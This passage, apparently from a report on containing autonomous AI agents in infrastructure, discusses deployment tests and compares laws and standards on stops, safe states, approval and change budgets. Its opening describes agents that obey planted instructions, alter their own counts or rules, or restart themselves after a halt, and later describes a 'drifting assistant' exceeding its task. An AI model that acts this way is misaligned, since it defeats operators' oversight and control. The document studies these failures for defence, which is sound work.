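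Deployment should also wait if the agent can alter the count or the rules, or restart itself after a halt, or if any change ends in a state that staff can neither complete nor reverse. If the agent obeys the planted instruction but the gateway stops the resulting change, deployment can still go ahead, because the design assumes that agents will sometimes be fooled. If the change goes through, deployment should wait.

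The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the gateway, the tools or the agent's permissions. After a change of AI model, the operator has to repeat the avoidance test but not the scripted tests, which don't rely on the model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also proposes measuring how many approvals each incident requires and how long they take. A new model that sends twice as many approval requests could exhaust the reviewers even if every request is reasonable.

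## Check the design against the law

A halt that passes its tests may still not comply with the law. Rules on automation in infrastructure and markets impose four kinds of requirements: a way to stop the system, a safe state for it to stop in, a person's approval, and a limit on accumulated change (a change budget). Change budgets are by far the least common.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to protect the mains is probably a safety component, but one that adjusts a data centre's cooling only to save energy may not be, even though its mistakes could shut down servers.

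The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in critical infrastructure. The later one applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

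Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. That covers the first two demands, but the Act doesn't define a safe state. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that whether an AI agent has reached one depends on which part of it was stopped and what was preserved. The designer therefore has to define one, and a tested fallback mode is the obvious candidate, though the Act mentions backup plans only as something a provider may use.

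The Act also does not require a person to approve an infrastructure system's changes beforehand. With some exceptions, it does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, so its drafters could have required similar approval for infrastructure changes.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues find that providers have to specify oversight measures but deployers have no clear duty to carry them out. Perez adds that the deployer has no independent way to find the risks that should make it suspend the system. Public authorities can order a provider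 to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they can't use the stop button themselves, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

A provider could narrow the first gap by building a change budget into the product and stating the limit in the instructions, which deployers must follow. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty requires deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms, but deployers have much less to set up when the software already enforces the limit.

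Utilities that adapt an AI agent should also check whether they have taken on the provider's legal duties. This happens when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Perez observes that the duty to act can then pass to a company less able to stop the system than the one that built it.

### The North American grid standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes binding standards for companies that own and operate the high-voltage grid. One of these standards, CIP-010, has been enforceable since 2016 and covers the computers that matter most to the grid's reliability. For each computer, the company must record a baseline of the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise and document every change from this baseline. The standard's examples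 of acceptable evidence include an authorisation by a person or group with the authority to give it.

CIP-010 has the clearest binding approval requirement in any of the infrastructure rules. If an AI agent patched a control-room server without authorisation, the company would be in breach. But the baseline doesn't include operating settings, so an agent could repeatedly change a power station's output target without needing authorisation under CIP-010.

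For the most critical systems, the company must also check for departures from the baseline at least once every 35 days and investigate any that nobody authorised. This resembles the count described earlier of the distance from the last approved state. But the standard does not limit the number of changes, so a company could properly authorise a thousand in a month. It also does not require a stop or a safe state, because its purpose is to protect computers from tampering and misconfiguration. Two related standards cover incident response and recovery, but Perez notes that neither requires a company to be able to deliver its service without AI.

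### Official advice on AI in operational technology

The fullest official description of something like a staged halt is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure but, according to its disclaimer, imposes no requirements.

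The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They also want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for triggering the failsafe, for example when the AI system's output falls below a safety or performance standard. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI system in an incident. When buying equipment, they should make sure that they, not the vendor, control when its AI features are switched off.

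This advice covers the first three demands well. CISA and its partners come close to covering the fourth when they discuss AI that updates control logic. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. An operator could read "changes of state" as permission to count them, but the agencies don't propose a total. A controller could make 500 small changes, each within safe bounds, without crossing any threshold they describe.

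The guidance's worked example of monitoring is a maintenance system that can only read data, so it doesn't show how the advice would apply to an agent that acts. The guidance also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. An operator who ignored this would break no rule by doing so, but might struggle to defend the choice after an accident.

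### American states and Congress

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, mainly restricts government limits on the private use of computing. It also requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deployment. The policy must take recognised standards into account, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The bill as introduced would have required a way to shut the AI down, but the final text does not. A careful operator would still include a halt in the policy.

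California's SB 833 would have gone further by requiring a person to monitor AI that state agencies use in critical infrastructure and approve its proposed actions before they took effect. It was not among the AI bills that became law in 2025, and Perez's survey of AI rules in October 2026, which doesn't claim to be exhaustive, lists no Californian statute of this kind. An operator should therefore not treat the bill as binding.

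California and New York have laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents, but neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt a model. New York's takes effect in January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

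The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not enacted, has a similar safeguard. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring measures such as moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version. Of the American proposals, this bill comes closest to combining a stop with a fallback mode.

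### Trading rules already limit repetition

Since January 2018, the EU has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so they can stop one without stopping the rest. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, though, so it may leave a firm with a large position rather than in a safe state.

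The fourth demand, in the same regulation, is that a firm limit how many times an algorithmic strategy can be applied automatically. After a number of repeated executions that the firm sets in advance, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The American market access rule also caps a running total, but measures it in money.

The EU rule lacks much of what infrastructure needs. It treats every execution alike, has no intermediate step, and requires no evidence that the cause of a problem is gone. But it shows that a legislature can require a limit on accumulated action without setting the number. A similar rule for utilities could require each operator to set a change budget, justify it, and name the person who may restart the automation.

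### The argument of *The Law of Stop*

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop depends as much on institutions as on a device. The law has to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy for an escalator, because anyone can see the danger and press the button. They are harder for a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. American workplace law therefore requires procedures for emergency shutdown by qualified operators. California also lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and gives the operator in charge of the unit authority to order one.

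Perez considers AI agents even harder to stop, because different companies may control the model, the program that carries out its instructions, the tools it uses and the servers involved. Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent, and shutting down one server may not prevent someone from starting the program on another. Existing law gives no single party the power to stop every part of the system.

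His survey of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies supports this. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those cover systems in operation: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law and Vietnam's AI law. Under the South Korean law, the head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

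Perez also had two language models from different companies classify reports in a public database of AI incidents. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal authority. For the most autonomous systems, a group that includes vehicles and robots, the missing element was technical capacity in 30 of 35 cases. These figures are rough, because Perez checked 24 incidents on which the two models agreed and overruled them in five. The 80 percent also can't show how often stops fail in general, because the database collects harms and may omit cases where a stop worked in time.

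Perez's "drifting assistant", an AI system that goes beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, is his most relevant scenario for a change budget. No single step justifies a stop, so existing law provides no trigger for one. He calls for triggers that detect patterns across steps, and cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average almost four steps in advance. But his detailed proposals don't include a limit on accumulated change.

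They do include other parts of a staged halt. Everyone who controls part of an agentic system would have to maintain a way to stop it and agree on a plan before deployment. Emergency orders would expire unless renewed, and would state the conditions for restarting. Some irreversible actions would have a waiting period. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide a defined minimum service while their AI is interrupted. This last duty would help infrastructure most, because it would make a fallback mode compulsory. His proposal for a manual stop that anyone present can use suits an overheating oven better than a substation, where a mistaken stop could cut off a hospital's power.

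### Whether stops and rollbacks work for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the tools themselves will work. They object that someone has to specify a kill switch's triggering events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent acts by itself in new situations. This is a strong objection to a list of forbidden events but a weaker one to a count of effects. Azure's count of failed servers halted the leap-day bug although nobody had foreseen it. The objection still applies to harm that no count registers, such as a leak of confidential data from servers that all appear healthy.

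One objection to rollbacks is that they need a clearly defined safe state to return to. Another is that an agent may do something irreversible. A network configuration usually has an earlier version that worked, so finding a safe state is often manageable. But a rollback can't undo an irreversible action, and neither Article 14 nor the EU trading rule requires approval before one.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, although agents may act far faster than anyone can read. A change budget reduces this problem, but each pause also reduces the speed that made the agent worth using, a drawback they note for oversight in general. They also find that providers depend on model makers for information that the Act doesn't require in enough detail. An operator's own tests are therefore better evidence than a certificate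 of compliance.

### The rules compared

None of the AI or infrastructure rules in the table requires a limit on accumulated change, so an operator could comply with all of them and still let an agent make any number of individually acceptable changes. The table covers laws, standards and official guidance, but excludes bills that have not become law.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Since | Way to stop | Safe state | Human approval | Limit on accumulated change |
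|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure systems | Providers and deployers | From December 2027 | Yes | Yes, but undefined | No | No |
| CIP-010 | Owners and operators of the North American grid | 2016 | No | No | Yes, for changes to the baseline | No |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Nobody | December 2025 | Advised | Advised | Advised | No |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | 2025 | No | No | No | No |
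| South Korea's emergency shutdown | Developers, providers and users | 2020 | Yes, on an agency's request | No | No | No |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers | March 2026 | Yes, after a serious incident | No | No | No |
| EU algorithmic trading rule | Investment firms | January 2018 | Yes | No | Yes, to restart after the limit | Yes, on repeated executions |
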